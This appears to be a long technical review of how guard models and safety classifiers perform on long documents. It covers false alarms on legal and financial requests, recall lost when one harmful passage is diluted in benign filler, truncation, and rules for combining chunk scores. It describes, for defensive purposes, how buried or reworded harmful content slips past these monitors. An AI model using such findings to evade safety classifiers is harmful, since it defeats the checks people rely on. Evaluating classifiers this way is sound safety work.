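Confidence can help identify a model's more accurate choices even when it is miscalibrated. On ModerationBench, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.8 in 72% of its choices, and 94% of those were right, compared with 87% of all its choices. On PluRule, a set of Reddit comments where the model had to pick the rule that a comment broke, 41% of choices reached 0.8, and 68% of those were right. That was higher than its 54% accuracy over all choices, but well below the 80% or more expected if its confidence were calibrated.

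### Requests written from financial and legal policies

*Poly-Guard*, the benchmark with examples based on the California bar's rules, has over 100,000 items across eight fields, drawn from more than 150 policy documents. (The guard model PolyGuard-7B is separate.) The financial items come from five publications, including a 2025 oversight report by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and a US Treasury report on AI in financial services. The legal items come from seven publications, mostly guidance for lawyers and courts on using AI.

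OpenAI's model o4-mini read each publication two pages at a time and extracted rules about what a language model should not do, such as help launder money or forge evidence. For each rule, it wrote five malicious requests and five harmless ones. It then reworded the malicious requests to appear well-intentioned while still asking for the same thing. The legal part has 200 rules, 2,000 requests, and 1,658 conversations, which were made by having o4-mini answer the requests and dropping the refusals.

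The prompt asked for requests that were as detailed and long as possible but each fit on a single numbered line, so most are probably a paragraph or less. They use financial and legal vocabulary, but they are instructions to a chatbot, whereas the FINRA report is a long document that mostly describes risks. A guard model could do well on the requests and still do badly on the report o4-mini derived them from.

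Surrounding text can help a guard model when it concerns the same request. In code and cybersecurity, the two fields where *Poly-Guard* compares formats, most guard models had a higher F1 on conversations than on single requests. A conversation usually makes the user's purpose clearer. Most pages of a long report are unrelated to any one harmful passage, so they may not help in the same way.

*Poly-Guard* does not measure calibration. It evaluates guard models by their verdicts because some services return no scores and there is no clear evidence that the others' word probabilities are calibrated.

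### False alarms in finance and law

For each field, the main results of *Poly-Guard* give F1 and recall. If harmful and harmless items are equally common, the false positive rate f follows from these and can be estimated as

f = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall

The false positive rates below are estimated from this formula and are approximate because the published figures may be averages over several sets. For Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the legal estimates are within about 4 percentage points of the benchmark's reported rates for the California bar's rules.

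| Guard model | Finance: recall | Finance: false positives (est.) | Law: recall | Law: false positives (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49% | 49% | 49% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 63% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |

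The original Llama Guard had almost no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. OpenAI's older text moderation service caught even less, with a recall of zero in both fields. WildGuard had about as few false alarms but caught most of the malicious requests.

Llama Guard 2 and the larger Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless legal requests more often than malicious ones. On ToxicChat, they flagged 3% and 5% of harmless prompts, so a developer who tested them only on chat would not have discovered the problem with legal requests.

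WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian raised few false alarms on the same requests, so formal language can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is Meta's policy, which since Llama Guard 2 has included a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice that the original Llama Guard lacked. A harmless request for help with a contract could fall under that category even though *Poly-Guard* labels it safe. If so, the false alarms come from a difference in how harm is defined, and better calibration would not fix them.

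Rewording probably lowered recall too, because only the malicious requests were reworded to hide their purpose. People who write official reports rarely disguise a crime as a public service, so recall on openly harmful passages could be higher than these figures.

Even the better models would raise many false alarms in a real collection. If 1% of documents were harmful and the models performed as they did on legal text, about 17% of WildGuard's flags and 6% of Granite Guardian's would be correct.

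An archive that wants to use a Llama Guard model can test whether the policy in the prompt is causing false alarms. The model outputs a category with each flag, so staff could run it on a few hundred harmless court opinions and count how many flags fall under specialised advice. They could then delete that category from the policy and run the same opinions again. If most of the false alarms disappeared, the archive would need to change the policy before considering another model.

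## Harmful passages inside long benign text

The calibration studies tested guard models on texts of a few pages at most. An agency report can run to 30,000 words, with one harmful paragraph somewhere in the middle. In LongGuard, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues put a short labelled passage into harmless text, lengthened the text step by step, and counted how often guard models still flagged the passage.

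### A labelled passage in filtered Wikipedia text

The passages are user prompts and chat-model replies already labelled safe or unsafe in 17 public benchmarks. Their average length per benchmark ranges from 8 to 272 words.

Chen and colleagues made the filler from 500,000 sampled English Wikipedia articles, which they cut into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran several guard models on every chunk, once as a prompt and once as a reply, and dropped any chunk that a model flagged as unsafe in either role.

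Each passage went at the start of the filler, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The inputs had eight total lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. Every passage appeared twice at the same length and position, once in random filler and once in filler on a related topic. This gave 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 contained an unsafe passage. The correct verdict on each input was the passage's original label.

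Adding filler both dilutes the harmful passage and lengthens the input. A 120-word passage makes up 47% of a 256-word input but only 0.4% of a 32,768-word input, which is 128 times as long. Language models can do worse on long inputs whatever they contain. To separate the effects of dilution and length, Chen and colleagues built a control that fills inputs of the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, so all of the text is harmful.

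### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two Qwen models each have a strict and a loose mode. Average recall was 50 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest, while the average false positive rate changed by only about 1 point. The table shows eight of the configurations.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
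|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 57% | 39% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

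WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard do about equally well at 256 words, so a test on short text would give an operator no reason to prefer either. At 32,768 words, gpt-oss-safeguard still catches more than two thirds of the harmful passages, while WildGuard catches almost none. WildGuard was also one of the better models on the short financial and legal requests in *Poly-Guard*, so a classifier that handles formal vocabulary well can still miss harmful passages in long documents.

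Part of WildGuard's drop in performance at the longest length comes from the roughly 40% of its outputs that were not in the required format, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors whatever the passage's label. If these outputs are spread evenly over harmful and harmless inputs, an operator who sent them all to a reviewer could catch about 40% of the harmful inputs, but the reviewer would also have to check about 40% of the harmless ones. The longest inputs also exceed the 32,000-token window of WildGuard's base model, but recall had already fallen to 14% at 4,096 words, which fit well within that window.

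It is less clear why gpt-oss-safeguard's recall doesn't fall as much. It reasons before it answers, but so do GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's NemotronReasoning, whose recall fell by 44 and 63 points. gpt-oss-safeguard's false positive rate of about 20% would be a problem in a collection with few harmful passages. The rate could be lower on ordinary documents, though, because some of the harmless passages in the test come from benchmarks of prompts that only look dangerous.

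The average false positive rate stayed stable because increases in four models offset an average drop of about 8 points in the other 11 configurations. Those four were the same models that gave unreadable answers to at least 6% of the longest inputs. For most guard models, then, long filler pushes verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless passages.

Lowering the threshold can't fully solve the problem, because Qwen3Guard-Gen also becomes worse at telling harmful passages from harmless ones in long inputs. In strict mode at 32,768 words, it catches 33% of harmful passages with a false positive rate of 4.8%. In loose mode at 256 words, it catches 57% with a false positive rate of 3.6%, so it does worse on both measures with the long inputs.

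### Separating dilution from length

The control gives a first estimate of how much each effect contributes. These averages cover the 13 models, with the Qwen models in strict mode.

| Input | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage in Wikipedia filler | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| The passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% | 18 points |

Taken at face value, these results mean that length accounts for 18 points of the drop and dilution for the other 33. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause, which seems right, but the split is rough. The longest control inputs contain hundreds of copies of the passage. A model that handles the middle of a long input badly can still detect the harm from copies near the end, but it would miss a single copy in the middle. The control may therefore understate the effect of length.

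Research on general chat models supports this caution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts and the question in short maths, coding and multiple-choice problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x₂ equals 100, then wrote three lines later that it didn't have the value of x₂.

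When Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler, so that only the distance between facts and question had changed, accuracy still dropped by a similar amount. The size of the drop varies widely between models. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. None of these tasks is harm classification, but the results make it plausible that length itself lowers accuracy there too when the relevant passage appears only once.

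### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues also traced how dilution changes the verdict inside six of the guard models. A guard model computes its verdict at the last token of the input. There it draws on earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, filler takes weight away from the harmful passage even if each word of filler gets very little.

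Suppose a passage has 100 words, and each gets 100 times as much weight as a word of filler. If only the passage and the filler share the attention, the passage's share is

100 × 100 / (100 × 100 + number of filler words)

If a model gives each word of a 100-word harmful passage 100 times the weight of a benign word, the passage gets 10,000/10,156, or 98%, of the total weight in a 256-word input. In a 32,768-word input, its share falls to 10,000/42,668, or 23%, although each of its words still has 100 times the weight of a benign word.

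Between the shortest and longest inputs, the passage's share of the words fell by a factor of 128, but its share of attention in the six real models fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, so these models pick out the passage to a large extent.

The margin between a guard model's "unsafe" and "safe" logits determines its score, and a positive margin means a verdict of "unsafe". In all six models, the average margin on harmful passages shrank as the filler grew, and in several models the margin fell below zero for many inputs. In the control, attention to the passage rose with length, and the margins mostly held steady or grew slightly.

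Attention, margin and recall also vary together after adjusting for length. Across 48 combinations of model and length, the correlation is 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The 48 points come from only six models, so other differences between the models could produce part of these correlations, and Chen and colleagues do not treat them as proof of causation.

Their interventions provide better evidence. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and the 5% of heads most focused on the passage account for 28–52% of the attention it receives. Chen and colleagues selected 5% of heads that consistently favoured the passage over the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads had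 almost no effect. Attention in the selected heads therefore influences the verdict, but even an eightfold increase recovers only a small part of the lost recall.

Another intervention blocked attention to the filler, leaving only the passage and the chat template. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the models still called 24% of the inputs unsafe. Those verdicts look like false alarms, so blocking most of an input may disturb the models in other ways. Better use of the passage may therefore explain only part of the rise in recall.

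### When the score is an average

Dilution is easier to calculate for a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations of a chat model while it processes a prompt. A mean-pooled probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful passage has m of the n tokens, and harmful and harmless tokens score a and b, the result is

score = (m × a + (n − m) × b) / n

With a = 3, b = −1 and a threshold of 0, the probe flags the prompt only if the harmful passage makes up more than a quarter of it. The probe therefore misses a 500-token passage once the prompt reaches 2,000 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the score is −0.998, and a prompt with no harmful passage scores −1.

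Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such probes on harmful cybersecurity requests, both alone and next to whole repositories of harmless code. The harmless long prompts average over 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the harmful long prompts in a similar way. All the probes in the table were trained on short prompts.

| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts |
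|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted as a classifier | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 9% | 6% |

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily, but its weights also add up to 1, so enough code can still outweigh the request. When Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed no such training. Its small improvement may mean nothing, because the short and long prompts contain different requests. Still, its result shows that a large model can find a harmful request in far more text than LongGuard uses.

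### Other fillers and positions

Chen and colleagues repeated their test, replacing the original Wikipedia articles with real chat conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia as filler. They used 800 of the passages and the same six guard models.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Code | 84% | 66% | 49% |
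| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 51% | 39% |

Recall falls steeply in all three, so the problem is probably not limited to English encyclopedia prose. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages, too few to show whether recall falls faster in chat than in Chinese text.

The topic of the filler makes a smaller difference. In the main test, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher in related filler than in random filler, depending on length. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on the same topic keeps a model sensitive to risk. This is mildly encouraging for institutional documents, where a harmful passage usually shares its topic with the pages around it. But a more sensitive model might also raise more false alarms, and the comparison covers only recall.

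The position of a harmful passage affects recall much more in long inputs. In 16,384-word prompts, recall was 31 points higher for passages at either end than for those in between, compared with 7 points in 256-word prompts. For replies, the gap at 16,384 words was 18 points, and recall was highest at the start at every length. A court opinion usually opens with the parties and closes with the order, so the quoted evidence tends to fall in the middle, where guard models miss harmful passages most often.

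### Varying the harmful share at a fixed length

LongGuard's control compares two extremes at each length, an input that is harmful throughout and an input with one harmful passage. Chen and colleagues also sorted the main test's inputs by the share of words in the harmful passage. For prompts, recall was 74% when the passage made up at least half of the input and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. But shares that small occur mostly in the longest inputs, so length could explain some of the difference.

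Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50% while holding length fixed. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from tweets and Wikipedia comments into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They then asked three general chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to list the numbers of the harmful sentences. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

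At a fixed length, both precision and recall rose with the share of harmful sentences. A larger harmful share raises precision automatically, but it doesn't by itself raise recall, so the rise in recall is good evidence that dilution has a separate effect. Recall also fell as the lists got longer, which is consistent with length having its own effect, though a longer list with the same harmful share also contains more harmful sentences to find and write down. In another test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Precision and recall both fell, but this test, like LongGuard's main one, changes share and length together.

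When Llama 3 was given sentences from a hate speech dataset one at a time, it called 71% of them harmful, although the true share was 38%. When given a list of sentences, the models flagged roughly the right number but often the wrong ones. An archive could perhaps use the counts from lists to decide which files to check first, but it couldn't rely on the models to mark the passages that need redaction.

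The models found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm. On single sentences, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of explicitly offensive posts and 59% of implicitly offensive ones. In lists of 1,500 tokens, all three models again did better on explicit harm. Harm in a formal register is more often implicit, so harm in a long report could be hard to detect because of both its implicitness and the report's length.

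The results on position agree only partly with LongGuard's. Harmful sentences at the start of a list were generally the easiest to find, but those at the end were harder than those in the middle. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that the lists have no continuous argument. This makes the test well controlled, but possibly easier than a coherent document, where a model has to follow the text to recognise some of the harm.

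### One added document

A study of retrieval seems at first to contradict dilution. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how often the added documents change a guard model's verdict. They added five Wikipedia passages, typically a little over 1,000 characters long, to each of 6,795 harmful questions. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are general models they prompted to act as guards.

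The added text changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, and 72% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. It also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on chat models' replies, even though the replies stayed the same. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single document caused most of the changes, and using up to ten added few more. She et al. conclude that the amount of text is probably not the main cause. If dilution were the cause, we would expect each additional document to do more damage.

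Much of the conflict comes from the measure used. She et al. count every changed verdict, whether it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the same count can correspond to very different increases in the miss rate. For Llama Guard 4, 55% of the changes were for the worse with one document and 95% with ten. If 24% of its verdicts changed in both cases, which is its rate with five documents, one document would raise the miss rate by 24 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 2.4 points, and ten would raise it by 24 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 21.6 points. For Llama Guard 3, the share of changes for the worse rose from 50% to 75%.

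The scale of the test also matters. A 15-word question makes up 100% of a prompt with no documents, about 8% with one 170-word document, and 0.9% with ten, so most of the drop comes with the first document. Ten documents total roughly 1,700 words, and several guard models in LongGuard still did well at that length.

With harmless questions, only 33% of the changes were for the worse, and the false positive rate fell. She et al. suggest that ordinary informational text pushes guard models towards "safe", the direction most models moved in LongGuard. Telling the models to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changes in three of the five models when the models checked questions, but in four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse.

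The results most likely reflect two effects. Any unfamiliar addition changes some verdicts in both directions, mostly when the first document is added. More harmless text then moves verdicts towards "safe", at least in the Llama Guard models, as dilution predicts. Extra documents had less effect on the two gpt-oss models when they checked questions, much as with gpt-oss-safeguard in LongGuard.

### Text beyond the cut-off

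Truncation can remove a harmful passage from the classifier's input, whereas dilution only weakens the passage's influence. If a classifier processes only the first 512 tokens, or about 380 words, of a 32,768-word report, and a short harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the report, the classifier receives the passage about 1% of the time. Changing the classifier's threshold can't help it detect the passage in the other 99% of cases, because it never receives the text.

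Ronchetti (2026) found in November, in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, that how much a cut-off matters depends on where the evidence is in the text. kNNGuard compares a new text with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and scores it by the ones it most resembles. It does this twice, once with a language model's activations and once with a small text-embedding model that processes only the first 256 tokens.

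Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the truncated comparison scored 0.81 and 0.76 in the two test setups, even though it ignored most of each prompt. It could do this because these prompts are about a harmful subject from start to finish, and their first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. A report with one harmful paragraph on page 40 is very different, because almost all of its text is harmless.

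Ronchetti's other task was to detect answers that a source passage doesn't support. In each input, the passage comes first and the question and answer come last. The cut-off removed the question and answer from 61–66% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and from all longer ones. The truncated comparison performed close to chance. Truncation can't be the only reason, because the comparison did no better on inputs short enough to fit. Comparing overall similarity is also a poor way to check an answer against a source.

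The activation-based comparison covers the whole text, but it also did badly on long harmful prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.55. All of its stored examples were short. When Ronchetti used long examples for long prompts, AUROC rose to 0.72. Classifiers may therefore do worse on long prompts partly because the examples they were given are too short, which is easier to fix than a limit of the model itself.

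### No test has used legal or government filler

None of these studies places harm in court opinions, statutes or official reports. Results on such documents could differ greatly from LongGuard's in particular, because its main filler contains only text that a group of guard models had already classified as safe. Many pages of a murder appeal would fail that screening. With such pages as filler, recall might be higher than in LongGuard because the surrounding text would raise the score, but the false positive rate would probably be higher too. The nearly unchanged average false positive rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to a criminal court's archive.

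Inserted passages may also be easier for a model to detect than harmful content written as part of the document. LongGuard's passages are chat prompts and replies, and a request to a chatbot stands out in an encyclopedia article. A harmful recommendation in a committee report has the same style and topic as the paragraphs around it. It may also be spread over several pages, so that no single passage would be labeled harmful.

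A researcher could not simply repeat the experiment with court opinions as filler, because LongGuard assumes that the surrounding text never changes a passage's correct label. That assumption is reasonable when a harmful request sits between two unrelated articles. In a court opinion, the surrounding text can change the correct label, so a lower score may be correct, as it probably was for some of the Supreme Court sentences that scored lower in context. Human readers would have to relabel each passage in its new context before anyone could count the misses.

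## Combining chunk scores into a document verdict

When a harm classifier scores a report in chunks, the operator needs an aggregation rule to turn the chunk scores into one decision about the report. The rule can matter as much as the classifier, because different rules can turn the same chunk scores into a document score close to 0 or close to 1.

### Five rules applied to one report

Suppose a program cuts a 30,000-word agency report into 200 chunks of 150 words. One chunk contains a harmful paragraph and scores 0.95, and the other 199 score 0.02. The operator could use any of these rules:

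- Maximum: the document gets its highest chunk score. Flagging a document when its maximum exceeds the threshold is the same as flagging it when any chunk does.
- Mean: the document gets the average of its chunk scores.
- Share flagged: the document gets the fraction of its chunks that exceed the threshold, and the operator decides how large a fraction is too large.
- Noisy-OR: each score counts as an independent probability that the chunk is harmful, and the document gets the probability that at least one chunk is, which is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ).
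- Learned pooling: a model trained on labelled documents learns how to combine the chunks. Some versions average only the few highest scores, which is called top-k pooling.

The table compares this report with a routine report, where all 200 chunks score 0.02, and with a harmless appeal filing in a murder case, where 40 chunks of quoted evidence score 0.60 and the rest score 0.02. All the scores are invented.

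| Rule | One harmful paragraph | Routine report | Harmless murder appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.136 |
| Share of chunks above 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Mean of the five highest | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.999 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Only the maximum ranks the harmful report first. The mean gives it almost the same score as the routine report and puts the murder appeal well above both. Percentiles have the same weakness. The 97.5th percentile, which the Supreme Court study used to summarise each opinion, leaves out the five highest-scoring chunks out of 200, so it would give the harmful report a score of 0.02.

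Noisy-OR gives the routine report 0.98, which looks absurd but follows from its assumptions. If each of 200 chunks really had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the report would contain four harmful chunks on average and would almost certainly contain at least one. But a score of 0.02 usually just indicates that the model detected nothing harmful. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 per chunk and the scores reflected that, noisy-OR would give the whole report 0.02. The rule therefore needs scores accurate to a few parts in ten thousand at the bottom of the scale, but guard models are often miscalibrated by ten percentage points or more.

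### False alarms under the any-chunk rule

The maximum has its own problem with long documents. If each harmless chunk has a false positive rate f and errors are independent, the chance that a harmless document of n chunks gets flagged is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 200, F is 87%. A classifier that is wrong about one harmless chunk in a hundred would flag almost nine harmless reports in ten. To hold F to 5%, the rate per chunk must be

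f = 1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.026%

or about one false alarm in 3,900 chunks. The operator can get there by raising the threshold, but some harmful chunks will then fall below it too.

Requiring more than one flagged chunk also reduces false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk, only about 5% of harmless reports have five or more flagged chunks. But a report with a single harmful paragraph would reach five only if at least four other chunks were falsely flagged, which happens about 14% of the time. This version of the share rule suits harm that runs through a document and is nearly useless for an isolated passage.

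### Academic papers and the word list

*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a large audit of ten collections used to train AI models, shows how strongly length affects an any-sentence rule. The team ran a small classifier (apparently a version of profanity-check, one of the filters in the Supreme Court study) on every sentence and counted a document as toxic if it flagged any sentence. They also searched the documents for a list of possibly offensive words.

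| Collection | Median length (tokens) | Documents toxic by classifier | Documents toxic by word list | Listed words per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 227 | 5.8% | 0.01% | 1 |
| RedPajama (mostly web pages) | 514 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 291 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 634 | 16.5% | 13.8% | 477 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 4,582 | 9.6% | 17.0% | 136 |

Academic papers rank as the most toxic of the ten collections by the word list, which Elazar and colleagues call perhaps surprising. The papers' length probably explains this. Listed words are 3.5 times as common per token in OpenWebText, but the median paper is seven times as long as the median OpenWebText document, so it has more chances to contain one. The same method could make an agency's 200-page reports look more toxic than its press releases just because they are longer.

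The audit's matches also appear to cluster within papers. The papers average 0.73 listed words. If these were scattered at random over papers of equal length, about 52% of papers would contain at least one. Only 17% do, and those average more than four. A paper that discusses offensive language or uses a listed word in a technical sense probably repeats such words.

### When errors cluster

False alarms from a trained classifier should also cluster, because the chunks of one report share a subject and a style. Suppose 90% of harmless reports have a false positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, and the other 10%, which concern violent crime, have a rate of 9.1%. The average rate is still 1%. The any-chunk rule flags 18% of the ordinary reports and nearly all of the crime reports, for a total of 26%, compared with 87% if every report had the 1% rate.

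Clustering therefore makes the overall figure better than the formula predicts, but it also concentrates the errors. A developer who filtered training data this way would keep most of the harmless reports but lose nearly all of those on violent crime. Basing the threshold on the average chunk's 1% error rate can't correct this, because no report in the example has that rate.

### Overlap, chunk size and a trend in peer reviews

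Splitting a document into chunks can cut a harmful passage in two, leaving too little in either chunk to trigger a flag. If a 120-word passage sits at a random position, 128-word chunks cut it 93% of the time and 512-word chunks cut it 23% of the time. Larger chunks also create fewer chances for a false alarm, but they again dilute the harmful passage with the text around it.

Overlapping the chunks keeps many passages from being split. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, used overlap when they scored 73,089 peer reviews of computer science papers for toxicity. Their classifier could take 510 tokens at a time, so they split longer reviews into 510-token windows, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one, and gave each review its highest window score. Any passage of up to 254 tokens is complete in at least one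 window.

Overlap increases the number of chunks. If each chunk in the 200-chunk report shared half its text with the next, there would be 399 chunks, and with an independent 1% error rate per chunk, the share of harmless reports flagged would rise from 87% to 98%. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring chunks share text and tend to trigger the same errors. Overlap is worse for noisy-OR, which counts shared text as separate evidence. If one ambiguous sentence gives two chunks a score of 0.3 each, noisy-OR combines them into 0.51.

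Lu and colleagues found that toxicity rose after 2017, apart from a sharp drop in 2021, when the NeurIPS conference moved its reviews to the more public OpenReview platform. They suggest that reviewers were briefly more civil because their reviews were more visible. But under the maximum rule, longer reviews have more chances to score high. A 500-token review has one window and a 1,000-token review has three, so if reviews grew longer, measured toxicity could rise with no change in tone. The 2021 drop could also have occurred because NeurIPS reviews first entered the data that year, if they were shorter or politer than the others. The study's robustness checks cover its measures of attention, ideas and researchers' moves between fields, but not toxicity. Scoring only the first window of every review would be a simple way to test whether length affected the results.

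### Chunked detection on long inputs

LongGuard, the study that hid labelled passages in harmless text, tests the any-chunk rule with guard models most directly. Chen and colleagues split each input into non-overlapping chunks, ran the guard model on each one, and called the input unsafe if the model flagged any chunk. The table gives averages over six guard models for the longest inputs, 32,768 words. The recall figures for chunked inputs are estimates from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

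| Chunk size | Chunks | F1 | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 78% | 35% | 79% (est.) |
| 256 words | 128 | 78% | 45% | 85% (est.) |
| 128 words | 256 | 77% | 58% | 90% (est.) |
| 64 words | 512 | 76% | 75% | 95% (est.) |

Chunking recovers most of the lost recall without retraining or access to the model's internals. But going from 512-word to 64-word chunks more than doubles the false positive rate, while F1 barely changes. About 58% of the test inputs are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 73%. If only 1% of reports were harmful, about 2% of the flags with 256-word chunks would be correct. Some of the recall is also accidental, because a false alarm on the filler counts as catching the harmful passage.

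Chunks of 128 words gave the best average F1 for inputs from 1,024 to 16,384 words. For 256-word inputs, leaving the text whole worked slightly better than any chunk size.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a version that picks the chunk size for each guard model according to the input's length and whether the input is a prompt or a reply. It also keeps any "unsafe" verdict the model gives on the whole text. They chose the chunk sizes using one part of their data and tested them on the rest and on four other sets of long inputs.

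| Guard model | F1, whole input | F1, chunked | Average change over five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% | 77% | +26 points |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 48% | 80% | +40 points |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 54% | 83% | +40 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 76% | 84% | +23 points |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 80% | 85% | +2 points |
| PolyGuard-7B | 81% | 83% | −0.1 points |

The gains are largest for models that did badly on whole inputs, and PolyGuard gains nothing overall. YuFeng-XGuard's average gain is misleading because most of it comes from one set of attack prompts, where 88% of the model's answers on whole inputs had been unreadable. Without that set, the average is 6 points. Two of the five sets contain only harmful prompts, so they can't show an increase in false alarms.

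On the held-out LongGuard inputs, this version raised the average false positive rate from 17% to 29%. On one set of long replies, the rate fell from 25% to 24%. Chunking can't remove a false alarm if the program keeps every "unsafe" verdict on the whole text, so the drop probably comes from long inputs that had produced unreadable answers, which the researchers count as errors.

The method processes 1.4 times as many tokens as a single pass for a 256-word input and 2.9 times as many for a 32,768-word input. Some of the extra tokens come from the pass over the whole text, and some presumably come from the policy text, which the program must repeat with every chunk. Choosing the chunk size for each case improves results only slightly. One fixed setting raised the average result over the five test sets from 62% to 82%, and the full version reached 84%.

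Chen and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the text whole and sharpens the attention heads that focus on harmful passages. It takes at most 1.8 times as much compute as a single pass and raises the false positive rate only to 22%, but F1 reaches 76% instead of 82%. It also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't give customers.

### Why real reports would raise more false alarms

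Because guard models had already cleared LongGuard's main filler as safe, the false alarms in the tables come from unusually clean documents.

The false positive rate on this text rose with the number of chunks. With 64-word chunks, it was 22% at 4 chunks, 31% at 16, 64% at 256 and 75% at 512. False positives were possible despite the screening because the researchers had screened the text in pieces of up to 2,048 characters, and the smaller chunks divide it differently. The rise also slows, which suggests that the errors cluster. From 4 to 16 chunks, it corresponds to an error rate of about 1% for each added chunk, but from 256 to 512 it corresponds to only 0.15%. Averaging six guard models with different error rates could produce the same pattern.

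However, an archive might have a lower false-positive rate for a single chunk than LongGuard's 14%, because some of the test's harmless passages come from benchmarks of prompts that look dangerous. But the rate grows with length because of the filler, which screening had cleaned up. At 1% per chunk, a harmless report of 128 chunks would have a 72% chance of at least one flag, and 1% may be optimistic for a criminal court's files.

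Chen and colleagues also tried chunking with other types of filler. F1 rose by 24 points with chat, 12 with code and 17 with Chinese text, but they give no false positive rates for these inputs.

### Averages of chunks and scores of whole documents

Averaging chunk scores produces few surprises on a single page, so it looks like a safe choice. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested whether it reproduces the score that Perspective gives a whole document. They scored ten documents, each under 10,000 characters, first whole and then as averages over chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters.

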